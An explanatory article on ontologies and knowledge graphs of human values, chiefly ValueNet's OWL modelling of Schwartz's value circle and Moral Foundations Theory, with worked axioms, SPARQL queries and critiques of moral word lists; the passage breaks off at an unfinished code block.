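# Knowledge graphs and ontologies of human values for machine reasoning

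## What are value ontologies and value knowledge graphs?

A value ontology is a formal vocabulary of human values, such as care, loyalty or security, written so that software can draw conclusions from it. A value knowledge graph stores facts that link such values to words, concepts, situations or people. Both belong to knowledge representation, the branch of computer science that puts knowledge into a form programs can process. Their content comes mostly from psychology, where researchers have long tried to list what people care about and measure how much they care.

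*Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) analyses the sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship." This example illustrates how ontologies and knowledge graphs differ from two simpler resources, word lists and labelled datasets.

A word list assigns words to moral categories. It might put "protest" under rebellion and "dictatorship" under oppression. A program then scores a text by counting the words that match each category. Because the program matches spelling and not meaning, it also counts "protest" as rebellion in "they protest their innocence."

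A labelled dataset pairs whole sentences with readers' judgements of them. An annotator might mark the protest sentence as expressing liberty and not tradition, and a model trained on thousands of such judgements learns to imitate them. The labels don't include reasons, and different readers may label the same sentence differently. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), people rated a post pointing out that some disabilities are invisible. All the raters saw concern for others' equal treatment in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

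A knowledge graph stores information as separate facts, each in the form subject, relation, object. The graph that De Giorgis and colleagues query contains the facts "protest triggers Subversion" and "dictatorship triggers Oppression". Here, a trigger is a word sense, concept or other entity that the graph links to a value it evokes. The subject of the first fact is one sense of the noun "protest" in WordNet, a large database of English word senses, so the fact does not cover a man protesting his innocence.

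An ontology defines Subversion as a violation paired with the value Authority, as Oppression is with Liberty. It need not mention protests. Using both the graph and the ontology, a program can infer that the sentence relates to authority and liberty, although neither word appears in it.

Researchers disagree about where an ontology ends and a knowledge graph begins. In *Ethics in the Flesh*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, De Giorgis (2023) adopts a working distinction in which an ontology is the data model for a domain and a knowledge graph is data in graph form whose schema relies on one or more ontologies. By this distinction, a theory of values written in logic is an ontology, and a long list of what evokes each value is a knowledge graph.

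Both parts of the protest example belong to ValueNet, a set of connected ontologies and graphs that brings several theories of value into one framework. Also in 2022, Qiu and colleagues released an unrelated dataset called VALUENET, which labels more than 20,000 short text scenarios with human attitudes towards them and is used to train dialogue systems.

### Facts, axioms and queries

A class is a kind of thing, such as Violation, and an instance is a particular member of that class, such as Subversion. A relation connects things, as "triggers" connects protest to Subversion. An axiom is a statement stipulated to be true in the ontology. Inference is deriving new statements from facts and axioms, and a reasoner is a program that does this.

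Axioms also rule out inconsistent uses of an ontology's terms. The computer scientist Tom Gruber includes such constraints in his definition of an ontology, which De Giorgis quotes. In ValueNet, for example, an axiom limits each moral pair to exactly one value and one violation. If an editor gives the Authority pair a second violation and declares it distinct from Subversion, a reasoner can report the contradiction.

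De Giorgis writes ValueNet in OWL 2, the second version of the Web Ontology Language, a standard logic for stating classes, relations and axioms. Its facts are in RDF, the web standard for subject-relation-object triples. OWL 2 lets one name serve as both an instance and a class. In ValueNet, for example, Harm is both a single item in the theory and the class of all harmful situations.

Suppose that someone enters the first two of these lines:

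```
Authority opposedTo Subversion     (a fact)
opposedTo is symmetric             (an axiom)
Subversion opposedTo Authority     (the reasoner's conclusion)
```

Nobody entered the third line. It looks too obvious to be worth deriving, but a query can depend on it. The standard query language for RDF graphs is SPARQL. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a working draft from the web's main standards body, describes a query as a set of triple patterns. A pattern looks like a fact, except that any of its three parts may be a variable, and the answer consists of every way of filling the variables that matches the graph. With names shortened, this query asks which value a protest goes against:

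```
SELECT ?value
WHERE { :protest   :triggers   ?violation .
        ?violation :opposedTo  ?value }
```

The first pattern matches Subversion. The second pattern must then match a fact that begins with Subversion, and the only such fact is the one the reasoner inferred. The query returns Authority if that fact is present and nothing otherwise.

Ontology builders usually decide beforehand which questions people should be able to answer with the finished ontology. They use these competency questions first as a specification and later as a test. In eXtreme Design, the method De Giorgis follows, builders write them before they model anything. The questions for ValueNet's moral pairs include "Is there some value in the sentence y?" and which value opposes a given entity. A builder who can answer them all with the ontology has shown that its logic works as intended. It takes a different kind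 of test to find out whether ordinary readers would give the same answers.

### Schwartz's circle

One of the two theories that De Giorgis and colleagues put into logic is by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. He argues that people need values to meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another, and support the survival and welfare of their groups. The 1992 version of the theory has ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of values into 19.

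| Value (1992) | Goal | Values in the 2012 version | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement | Self-enhancement |
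| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (keeping up one's public image) | Self-enhancement, with face on the border of conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility | Conservation, with humility on the border of self-transcendence |
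| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | Dependability; caring | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

The table's rows are ordered so that joining the two ends, universalism and self-direction, forms Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and a single act can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of defying authority, which suits both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The four groups also form two axes, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. These conflicts apply to single acts, and Schwartz (2022) points out that people can and do pursue competing values through different acts at different times.

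This is awkward to write in logic because an ontology needs classes with clear boundaries, while Schwartz treats values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and in 1992 called the division into ten values "arbitrary". De Giorgis acknowledges that any ontology of a psychological theory is a translation and an approximation, and depends on how the modeller understood the original.

Psychologists measure these values with questionnaires. The 2012 version has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes what a person wants or finds important, and respondents say how similar that person is to themselves. Schwartz and colleagues gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them university students. The 19 values were statistically distinct, and their order mostly matched the prediction.

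The scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found that Schwartz's theory was the most common model of values, with 34 articles compared with 10 for moral foundations. But results don't always fit the theory's circle of values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports validations in more than 80 countries but describes the findings in China as inconsistent. *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample* reports that achievement correlated positively with benevolence–caring, which is opposite it on the circle, and that self-direction did not correlate negatively with tradition. An axiom that opposes self-direction to tradition would therefore match Schwartz's theory but describe those respondents poorly.

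### The pairs of Moral Foundations Theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out Moral Foundations Theory in 2004 to explain why moral judgements differ so much between cultures while the same few concerns keep turning up. They proposed five concerns, available to people everywhere but worked out differently in each society. A sixth, liberty, came later, and ValueNet includes it. Each concern pairs a value with its violation, and De Giorgis and colleagues give a supposed root for each pair:

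- Care and harm: attachment, and the ability to feel what others feel.
- Fairness and cheating: reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours that evolution rewarded.
- Loyalty and betrayal: life in families and clans, where alliances improved the odds of survival.
- Authority and subversion: hierarchies that humans inherited from primate societies.
- Sanctity and degradation: disgust, and the idea of the body as a temple that immoral acts can defile. Psychologists often call this value purity.
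- Liberty and oppression: solidarity, and the experience of unjustified violence or restrictions on freedom.

The list of moral foundations has never been fixed, because the theory's founders insist that there is more than one but not on how many. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality, which asks for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which asks for rewards in line with effort and merit. A program with a single Fairness class cannot distinguish someone who wants equal pay from someone who wants pay by results. The revised list has six foundations, as ValueNet's does, but it leaves out liberty, which ValueNet includes.

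The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items in two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, for instance whether some people were treated differently from others. In the second, they agree or disagree with moral statements. Comparing scores across countries is risky because, as Atari and colleagues recount, a study of a shorter form in 27 countries found that response patterns differed too much between countries for the scores to mean the same thing.

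### Why the two theories are not interchangeable

Schwartz's questionnaires measure which goals people find worth pursuing and how much they care about each relative to the others. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures what people take into account when they judge right and wrong. *The importance of moral fit to expectations of academic and professional wellbeing* illustrates the difference. Someone who values stimulation would probably find a person who values security a bit dull, but not immoral. Someone who cares strongly about purity would be expected to condemn a person who broke the rules of chastity. Studies find reliable links between personal values and moral concerns but treat the two as distinct.

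The word "opposed" causes trouble for anyone writing axioms because it means different things in the two theories. Moral Foundations Theory opposes care to harm, which is bad, while Schwartz's theory opposes security to a taste for novelty or independence, which is good and which some people value more than security. De Giorgis and colleagues note that Schwartz's circle contains no direct violations, only different aims and attitudes, and they give the two theories separate modules with separate relations of opposition. A program that merged those relations might conclude that skydiving violates security in the same way that assault violates care.

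The protest sentence also has a different interpretation in each scheme. In the moral pairs, it evokes Subversion and Oppression, which are both violations. In Schwartz's terms, it would more naturally be a case of self-direction or universalism taking priority over conformity, which involves no violation.

### Frames, roles and the word "victim"

People seldom name the values they are talking about. They mention a victim, a bribe or a broken promise, and the reader infers the value. To connect such words with values, ValueNet uses frames, an idea from the linguist Charles Fillmore. A frame is a schema of a typical situation and the roles that participants fill in it. The frame for cooking includes a cook, some food, and perhaps a container and a source of heat. Fillmore argued that nobody can know what a word means without knowing the frame behind it.

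*Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the approach with the word "victim", which makes sense only if someone has come to harm. Calling someone a victim therefore implies a harmful event, and often a person responsible for it, without mentioning either. A word list can place "victim" under harm, but the frame also shows why the word belongs there and which other participants a program should look for.

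De Giorgis and colleagues model each value as a frame, with roles such as agent, victim and beneficiary. A relation in OWL joins only two things at a time, but a moral event may have half a dozen participants. They therefore use a modelling pattern called description and situation, which treats the whole event as a single thing and links each participant to it by role.

A description defines a set of roles. A situation is a set of particular things, each of which fills a role. The situation satisfies the description if, for every role in the description, something in the situation fills it. Lazzari and colleagues take a sentence about a man who goes to prison because of certain charges. The man fills the role Suspect, and the charges fill the role Charges. If the description of Fairness had only these two roles, the situation would satisfy it. The situation would not satisfy a description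 that also included, for example, the role Judge, because the sentence mentions no judge.

A situation that satisfies one description can therefore satisfy another. In an example from De Giorgis, an event that satisfies the description of Killing is also an occurrence of Harm, so it satisfies the description of Harm too. A situation may also satisfy descriptions that contradict each other. Lazzari and colleagues treat a description as a perspective on an event, and one person may see fairness in an arrest where another sees oppression.

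Working descriptions are much larger than the toy version of Fairness. The ones Lazzari and colleagues use have 51 roles on average, many shared by several values, and a single sentence almost never fills them all. Their reasoner therefore computes the probability that a situation satisfies each description, rather than the yes or no that the strict definition would give.

### Why build one?

People build value ontologies partly to get a shared vocabulary. "Security" may mean personal safety in one project and the stability of the state in another, and a common identifier with a definition attached makes the difference visible. In ValueNet, each theory of values has its own module beneath a general notion of value, so a program can apply several theories to the same text without anyone deciding which is right. Builders also hope to derive information they didn't enter, since a few axioms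 let a reasoner answer questions that nobody prepared for.

Much of the appeal of a value knowledge graph is that people can trace its answers. De Giorgis describes the pipeline for detecting values as explainable and says its open web resources help transparency. Lazzari and colleagues argue that the decisions of a model trained on text, by contrast, are opaque, and that it is hard to know whether the model has understood a sentence or matched a pattern. With a graph, a critic who thinks that "protest" should not count as Subversion can find the fact that led to that classification and dispute it.

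However, language models may make these ontologies and knowledge graphs unnecessary. Google Scholar listed over 8,200 citations to Schwartz's three main articles on the theory by April 2012, so the models' training text must discuss it often, and a user can simply ask a model about values. Epstein and colleagues did roughly that when they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate some 87,000 social media posts for all 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave it a short description of each value, but no axioms, frames or triggers. They used the ratings only as a rough screen to choose posts for people to read. In the main comparison, human raters did not agree much with one another, and an off-the-shelf model agreed with them even less.

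## How does ValueNet write theories of values in logic?

ValueNet includes axioms, which Epstein and colleagues did without. De Giorgis and colleagues keep the axioms for each theory of values in their own module, so a user who distrusts a theory can leave its module out. Other modules list the words and things that trigger each value.

### A place for values among other concepts

ValueNet extends Framester, a knowledge graph that joins many existing resources and describes their contents as frames. These resources include WordNet, the source of the word sense in the protest example; FrameNet, a database of frames that follows Fillmore's theory; VerbNet, a lexicon of English verbs; and DBpedia, which turns the contents of Wikipedia into facts. Framester formally links these resources, so a single SPARQL query can go from a word to its senses, then to the frames they evoke, and finally to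 a value. Because ValueNet also represents values as frames, it could connect them to this network without a new dictionary.

All of this sits under DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, a foundational ontology that covers only the most general categories and leaves the rest to more specific ontologies. *DOLCE* (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2023) sets out four basic categories. Objects, such as people, tables and planets, are wholly present whenever they exist. Events, such as a tennis match, unfold over time, so only part of them is present at any moment. Qualities, such as the particular red of one rose, always belong to something else. Abstracts, such as sets, are in neither space nor time. The full DOLCE uses a logic too expressive for programs to compute with, so application builders rely on simplified translations. ValueNet uses one called DOLCE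 Ultralight, which, as De Giorgis explains, incorporates the description and situation pattern.

DOLCE contains nothing about morality, but anyone who places an ontology of values under it has to decide what kind of thing a value is. De Giorgis and colleagues make Value a kind of conceptual frame, which is a kind of description, which is a kind of social object. A value therefore exists in roughly the way a law or a plan does, because people share it. A particular act of kindness is a situation that satisfies the description of a value, not a value itself.

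### ValueCore and its three kinds of situation

ValueCore is the general module, and its vocabulary is small. Besides values, it has value situations, which are events that involve some value, and it distinguishes three kinds:

- In a recognition, someone takes a value to be present in some context.
- In an appraisal, someone judges a situation in the light of a value.
- In a commitment, someone commits to a value.

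A hospital manager might recognise loyalty in a nurses' strike but appraise the strike negatively because it harms patients, while the nurses are committed to that loyalty. A program that recorded only "loyalty" and "harm" would omit who held which view, so it could not distinguish this strike from one in which the nurses, not the manager, were worried about harm.

Each kind of situation is a frame with necessary, optional and external roles, and one situation can contain another. *Sandra* (2024), which describes a reasoner for ontologies of this type, gives an example in which Alice's purchase of a laptop and a company's part in the sale are two situations within a third, which also involves a faulty battery. In ValueNet, nesting can represent one person's opinion of another person's commitment, which the museum example requires.

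### Why a value is both a concept and a class

"Harm belongs to Moral Foundations Theory" and "harm is opposed to care" are statements about harm itself, while "his death was a harm" classifies an event as a harm. In OWL, facts relate individuals to one another, so the first two statements require Harm to be an individual. The third requires Harm to be a class, because an individual has no members.

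ValueNet therefore uses one name for both the class and the individual, a technique called punning. As an individual, Harm is a member of the class of Moral Foundations values, which is a subclass of the general class Value. This lets a program answer one of ValueCore's competency questions, namely what theories the ontology contains.

However, an OWL 2 reasoner treats the individual and the class as separate things that share a name, so facts about one do not carry over to the other. For example, it cannot infer anything about harmful and caring events from only the fact that Harm is opposed to Care. An editor who wants such an inference has to write another axiom.

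The descriptions do not separate the values very sharply either. Lazzari and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open language model, write sentences and label their fragments with roles. Each prompt included three example sentences for one value but did not mention values. The description of that value was the best match for only 30% of the sentences. Some of the sentences may not have expressed the value, since nobody had checked them. But Lazzari and colleagues attribute the result to the descriptions, which share many roles, such as Agent and Time. The probabilities for Care also tended to rise and fall with those for Degradation and Subversion, and they suggest that ValueNet may lack detail. If caring for someone and degrading them both involve an agent, an action and a time, listing those roles does little to distinguish them.

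### The axioms for Schwartz's circle

The Schwartz module, BHV, is meant to represent more than participants. It follows the version of Schwartz's circle of values in *Analysis of the third-order structuring of Shalom Schwartz's theory* (Corrons and Garay, 2019). The 19 values are at the bottom of the hierarchy, 12 broader values come next, and the four higher-order groups are above those.

The module also has two attitudes and two focuses, which correspond to the outer rings of Schwartz's diagram. An attitude is a general view of the world. One attitude is proactive and open to novelty, and Schwartz associates it with growth and freedom from anxiety. The other is reactive and protects the self from anxiety and threat. A focus indicates who is supposed to benefit most, either the person or society. With the names shortened, these are the axioms for the four groups:

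```
Conservation SubClassOf
    (attitude some SelfProtection) and (attitude only SelfProtection)
    and ((focus some Personal) or (focus some Social))

OpennessToChange SubClassOf
    (attitude some Growth) and (attitude only Growth)
    and (focus some Personal) and (focus only Personal)

SelfEnhancement SubClassOf
    ((attitude some Growth) or (attitude some SelfProtection))
    and (focus some Personal) and (focus only Personal)

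SelfTranscendence SubClassOf
    (attitude some Growth) and (attitude only Growth)
    and (focus some Social) and (focus only Social)
```

"Some" means that there is at least one, and "only" means that there are none of any other kind. Both are necessary, because a situation with no attitude at all would trivially satisfy "only". In plain words:

- Conservation always has a self-protective attitude and never any other. It may benefit the person or society.
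- Openness to change always has a growth attitude and a personal focus, and never any others.
- Self-enhancement has a personal focus and no other, but its attitude may be of either kind.
- Self-transcendence has a growth attitude and a social focus, and never any others.

The looser wording for self-enhancement follows the theory. Schwartz and colleagues place achievement on the border between growth and self-protection because people may seek success either to gain admiration and power or to confirm what they can do.

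SubClassOf works in one direction. If a situation is classified as self-transcendence, a reasoner can infer that the situation has a social focus, but it can't infer that a situation is self-transcendence just because the situation has a growth attitude and a social focus.

Another set of axioms puts the circle's two axes into logic. For conservation, it looks like this:

```
Conservation EquivalentTo
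    (opposingValueMotivation some OpennessToChange)
    and (opposingValueMotivation only OpennessToChange)
```

The other three groups have axioms of the same form, each referring to the group diagonally across the circle. EquivalentTo works in both directions, so a reasoner that had a complete list of what a situation was opposed to could infer which group the situation belonged to.

These axioms let a reasoner infer much of what an editor would otherwise have to enter by hand. For example, suppose an editor adds bungee jumping as an instance of stimulation. Stimulation falls under openness to change, so the reasoner concludes that bungee jumping has a growth attitude and a personal focus, and that its opposing motivation lies in conservation.

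### The lighter module for moral pairs

De Giorgis and colleagues describe the Moral Foundations module as having few axioms, because the theory itself consists of little more than pairs of values and violations. The module has classes for values, violations and pairs, and it limits each pair to one value and one violation. It also has a symmetric relation of opposition and a relation that links a violation to a norm it breaches. "Norm" is a DOLCE term, so the module connects violations to the same general category that an ontology of law or etiquette might use.

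This module has no equivalent of the "only" clauses for Schwartz's groups. Its axioms allow one event to evoke several values and violations at once, as De Giorgis and colleagues expect. This is useful when a theory changes. De Giorgis treats the two newer kinds of fairness, equality and proportionality, as subclasses of Fairness. Fairness would still be the one value in its pair, but both subclasses would share the single violation, Cheating. An employer who pays everyone the same, regardless of effort, honours equality but breaches proportionality. The module could record this act as both Fairness and Cheating without contradiction, but it could not express which kind of fairness the employer had breached.

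### Moral Molecules

A third module covers a theory by Oliver Scott Curry, who regards morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Curry lists seven elements: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and respect for property. Each is based on a strategy for cooperating and has a negative counterpart. Fairness, for example, is based on dividing disputed resources, and its counterpart is unfairness. De Giorgis writes these links as equivalences, so a reasoner that finds something based on division can classify it as fairness.

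The name comes from the idea that elements combine into "molecules". Fraternity, for example, combines family values with group loyalty because it means treating non-relatives as relatives. De Giorgis defines a molecule as anything with at least two elements, positive or negative, and used a program to generate a class for every combination. The thesis reports 16,637 molecules, but 14 elements taken two or more at a time make only 16,369 (2¹⁴ − 14 − 1).

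The classes are numerous but still imprecise. De Giorgis points out that the module records which elements a molecule contains but not how they relate. For example, a clan conflict in which two relatives lead opposing clans into a fight involves family values and group loyalty, as fraternity does, so it would probably end up in the same class.

### Two visitors and a painting

To show what the modules can infer, De Giorgis and colleagues imagine two gallery visitors looking at Andrea Gastaldi's painting of Pietro Micca, a soldier and patriot who set off explosives in a tunnel as enemy troops were entering it, and died in the blast. The first is proud of what Micca did and shares the value of patriotism. The second considers self-preservation more important than dying for one's country.

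In ValueCore's terms, Micca's act is a commitment. It sits inside two recognitions, one for each visitor, and each visitor's verdict on the act can be an appraisal. The Schwartz module then takes over. De Giorgis and colleagues classify the two values like this:

```
Patriotism         Security–societal      > Security       > Conservation
Patriotism         Benevolence–caring     > Benevolence    > SelfTranscendence
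Self-preservation  Self-direction–action  > SelfDirection  > OpennessToChange
```

Someone chose the classification in the first step of each line, using words that the builders had linked to each value. All later steps follow from the class hierarchy.

Self-preservation is the easier case. It belongs to openness to change, so it has a growth attitude and a personal focus, and it is opposed to something in conservation. These properties follow directly from the axioms.

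Patriotism inherits from both conservation and self-transcendence. Conservation allows a personal or social focus, while self-transcendence requires a social focus and excludes any other, so the reasoner infers that patriotism's focus is social. De Giorgis and colleagues draw the same conclusion and contrast it with the second visitor's personal focus. The contrast depends on classifying patriotism as a form of caring. If it were classified only under security, the conservation axiom would leave its focus open.

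These derivations describe the disagreement, with one view focused on society and the other on the individual, but they don't show which visitor is right. The module has a relation for recording that one value matters more than another, though it is meant for priorities that hold across cultures, not for one person's ranking.

In the Moral Foundations module's account of the same disagreement, the first visitor is thinking of the liberty of Italy, which triggers Liberty, and the second of Micca's sacrifice, which triggers Harm. De Giorgis and colleagues also infer that caring for Micca is an instance of Care, because it is opposed to the sacrifice, which is an instance of Harm. The axioms they describe for the module are not enough for this inference. Symmetry only lets a reasoner infer that the sacrifice is also opposed to caring for Micca. To infer Care, it would need another axiom stating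 that whatever is opposed to an instance of Harm is an instance of Care. That axiom would be easy to write, but it might count someone who opposes a harmful act out of spite as caring.

Liberty and Harm also belong to different pairs, and no axiom relates one pair to another. The module can therefore identify what each visitor cares about but can't infer that the two concerns conflict.

### The trouble with patriotism

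Patriotism's attitude is harder to work out than its focus. De Giorgis and colleagues write that it has both attitudes, which sounds reasonable, since Micca was defending his country from a threat and also giving himself up for others. But the axioms do not quite say that. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Patriotism belongs to conservation, so it has at least one self-protective attitude. Call this attitude *a*.
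2. Patriotism also belongs to self-transcendence, which allows only growth attitudes. Since *a* is one of patriotism's attitudes, *a* is a growth attitude.
3. Therefore *a* is both self-protective and growth-oriented.

If the ontology declares the two attitudes disjoint, meaning that nothing can be both, step 3 is a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so until an editor removes it, the reasoner cannot give a trustworthy answer to any query about the ontology, even one about values unrelated to patriotism.

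If the ontology doesn't declare the two attitudes disjoint, the reasoner accepts step 3, because OWL doesn't assume that classes with different names are disjoint. The reasoner then reports a single attitude that is both proactive and reactive. This result is consistent but gives the user little information, because the module has two attitudes to distinguish the two halves of the circle.

The paper doesn't include an axiom declaring the attitudes disjoint. The museum example is therefore consistent with the printed axioms, and the answer about patriotism's attitude is uninformative. Adding this axiom, which most readers would probably assume, would make the example contradictory.

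Patriotism's opposites have the same problem. De Giorgis and colleagues say that patriotism is opposed to both self-enhancement and openness to change. Because of the "only" clauses, everything patriotism opposes must belong to both groups. If an editor records that the first visitor's patriotism is opposed to the second visitor's self-preservation, the reasoner will infer that self-preservation is a form of self-enhancement, even though nobody classified it that way.

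One could argue that the classification is at fault. Schwartz's earlier definition of benevolence covers the welfare of people one has frequent personal contact with, and Micca had never met most of the people he died for. The 2012 definition refers to members of one's ingroup, which might include a whole nation. The case for security is stronger, because Schwartz's questionnaires include a country's safety from its enemies in their measure of societal security.

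Removing patriotism from benevolence would get rid of the clash. But the reasoner would then infer that Micca's patriotism had a purely self-protective attitude, which De Giorgis and colleagues associate with a "self-centered view of the world". This inference would be strange, because Micca blew himself up to stop an invasion.

The same clash would arise with other values. Schwartz and colleagues discuss a questionnaire item about the safety of loved ones, which mainly measures personal security but also expresses caring. They place humility on the border between conservation and self-transcendence and describe two versions of it. One is a growth value free of anxiety, and the other protects the self by complying with what society expects. An editor who therefore put humility in both groups would reach the clash by the same three steps.

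### Does self-preservation belong under self-direction?

De Giorgis and colleagues put self-preservation under self-direction–action, which Schwartz and colleagues define as "freedom to determine one's own actions". The items that measure it are about choosing one's own goals and relying on oneself. Self-preservation seems to fit better under personal security, defined as safety in one's immediate environment. One of the items that measure personal security is about living in secure surroundings and avoiding danger.

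The paper's choice has some support. In the second version of the scenario, the visitor thinks it useless to sacrifice oneself for any country, which could mean that people's lives belong to them and not to the nation. That would be a claim about self-direction. Survey questions about physical wellbeing also don't always group with security. In one of Schwartz's earlier surveys, an item on health fell in a region distant from security in 45% of 255 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues suspect that its meaning varies between cultures. But if the visitor's point is independence, "self-preservation" is a misleading name for it.

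If self-preservation were classed under security, it would belong to conservation, and its attitude would change from growth to self-protection. The axiom for conservation would leave its focus open, so the contrast between a personal and a social focus would disappear unless the class for personal security had its own restriction. The two visitors would even share a higher-order group, since patriotism is also partly a matter of security.

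Their disagreement would then be between personal and societal security, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. But in Micca's tunnel the two conflicted directly, because he could protect either the city or himself. Schwartz and colleagues present the circle as a pattern in which values people tend to find compatible. An axiom can't express that tendency, and a single dramatic choice can easily go against it.

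### From a continuous circle to separate classes

Patriotism is one example of a more general difficulty. Suppose that an editor declares the two attitudes disjoint and also the two focuses. The axioms then determine which pairs of groups a single situation can belong to:

| Pair of groups | Position on the circle | Can one situation belong to both? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation and openness to change | Opposite | No, the attitudes clash |
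| Self-enhancement and self-transcendence | Opposite | No, the focuses clash |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Adjacent | No, the attitudes clash |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | Adjacent | No, the focuses clash |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Adjacent | No, its opposite would have to belong to both conservation and self-transcendence |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Adjacent | No, its opposite would have to belong to both openness to change and self-transcendence |

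These axioms rule out every pair of groups, so no act can express values from two of them. This roughly matches Schwartz's theory for the two opposite pairs but contradicts it for the four adjacent pairs, since Schwartz holds that one act can easily serve neighbouring values. Freedom of thought and tolerance, for example, sit next to each other on the circle because both involve intellectual openness, yet under these axioms no act could express both. Hedonism, which has elements of openness to change and of self-enhancement, could not belong to both groups either.

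If the editor leaves out the disjointness axioms, a situation could be a case of any pair of values, even opposites such as conservation and openness to change, and the reasoner would not report a contradiction. So the module rules out too many combinations with the axioms and none without them. It handles values within a single group better. For example, defying authority can be a case of both self-direction and stimulation, because both fall under openness to change and inherit the same axioms.

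More modest axioms would avoid most of this. An editor could delete the "only" clauses for attitude and focus, and declare conservation disjoint from openness to change and self-enhancement disjoint from self-transcendence. Patriotism could then have two attitudes, one of each kind, which is what De Giorgis and colleagues appear to mean, and only neighbouring groups could overlap. Even this would be stricter than the theory, in which opposing values are only likely to conflict. A reasoner could no longer conclude, however, that an act of conservation has no growth attitude.

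Changing the four groups would not restore the order of the values, however. On Schwartz's circle, freedom of action is closer to stimulation and freedom of thought is closer to tolerance. The relations that De Giorgis and colleagues list for the module cover attitude, focus, opposition and priority across cultures, but not adjacency. A program can therefore look up what is opposed to security but not what is next to it. The module also lacks distances between values. Schwartz and colleagues warn that these distances may be unequal, and that values directly across from each other do not necessarily conflict most.

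Psychologists also divide up the circle. According to Schwartz and colleagues, all the studies that had used the theory before 2012 treated the ten values as discrete. This caused a statistical problem because, as Corrons and Garay note, the values have no exact limits, so questionnaire items end up measuring more than one of them. Researchers can still choose broad or narrow values to suit their purpose, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. A class hierarchy suits this practice well because once someone has classified an event under one of the 19 values, a program can retrieve it at that level or as part of one of the four groups.

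The other benefit is that mistakes become visible. In prose, it is easy to miss that "patriotism has both attitudes" is ambiguous, but anyone writing it in OWL has to decide whether it means two attitudes or one. Anyone with the axioms can then work out the consequences by hand, as above. A psychologist who disagrees with the placement of self-preservation can change one line and see which conclusions change.

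DOLCE offers another way to represent the circle that would keep its order. Borgo and colleagues distinguish a quality, such as the colour of a particular rose, from its position in a space of possible colours. If a rose and a book cover are the same shade, their colours are separate qualities that occupy the same position. Similarly, an ontology could give each value a position on Schwartz's circle, with patriotism somewhere between societal security and caring, so that it would not have to belong entirely to either. But OWL has no arithmetic for computing distances, so a separate program would have to do it. Someone would also have to decide how close to security a value must be to count as an instance of it.

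## How are values linked to words, concepts and facts?

In the museum example, someone had to link the word "patriotism" to societal security and to caring before any axiom could apply to it. A useful value graph needs thousands of such links, too many to enter one at a time. Researchers have tried two main ways of getting them. One is to take an existing word list made by psychologists and spread its categories through an existing knowledge graph. The other, used for ValueNet, is to choose a few words for each value by hand and use queries to collect the frames, word senses, verbs and encyclopedia entries connected to them.

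### The Moral Foundations Dictionary and its successors

Most of this work builds on the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list that Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009 and applied to religious sermons. It has 324 entries in eleven lists. Each of the five original foundations has one list for its virtue and one for its vice, and the last list holds general moral words such as "good" and "evil". Many entries are stems that end in a wildcard, so "care*" matches "cares" and "caring". Anyone who counts these words assumes that using a word from a foundation's list indicates a concern with that foundation. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning about hate speech, states this assumption explicitly.

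Hulpus, Kobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs meet Moral Values*, describe several weaknesses of the dictionary. Some entries are ambiguous, such as the stem "subver*", which is meant to catch challenges to authority but also matches "subversion" in its unrelated software sense. Graham and colleagues mostly chose words whose main meaning is moral and left out more ambiguous synonyms, so the matches tend to be right but a lot of moral language is missed. The dictionary also has no phrases, and every word in a list counts the same. Kobbe (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Structured Explanations for Arguments from Consequences*, notes that the wildcards also produce false matches, with "church*" matching "Churchill" and "defen*" counting "defenestration" as care.

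Later dictionaries fix some of these problems. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released a second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2019. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists some of its words, including "respect" and "obey" for the virtue of authority, and "follower" for the virtue of loyalty, which probably leads to errors on social media, where the word often just means a subscriber to an account. The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, by Frederic Hopp and colleagues (2021), has 3,270 words. According to *MoVa* (2025), which uses language models to classify morals and values, each word has a probability for each foundation instead of being assigned to a single list. The probabilities show how strongly a word is linked to each foundation, but they don't resolve ambiguity, because a word has the same probabilities in every sentence.

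Other researchers turn the dictionary into a direction in space. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) computes an axis for each foundation from the extended dictionary:

```
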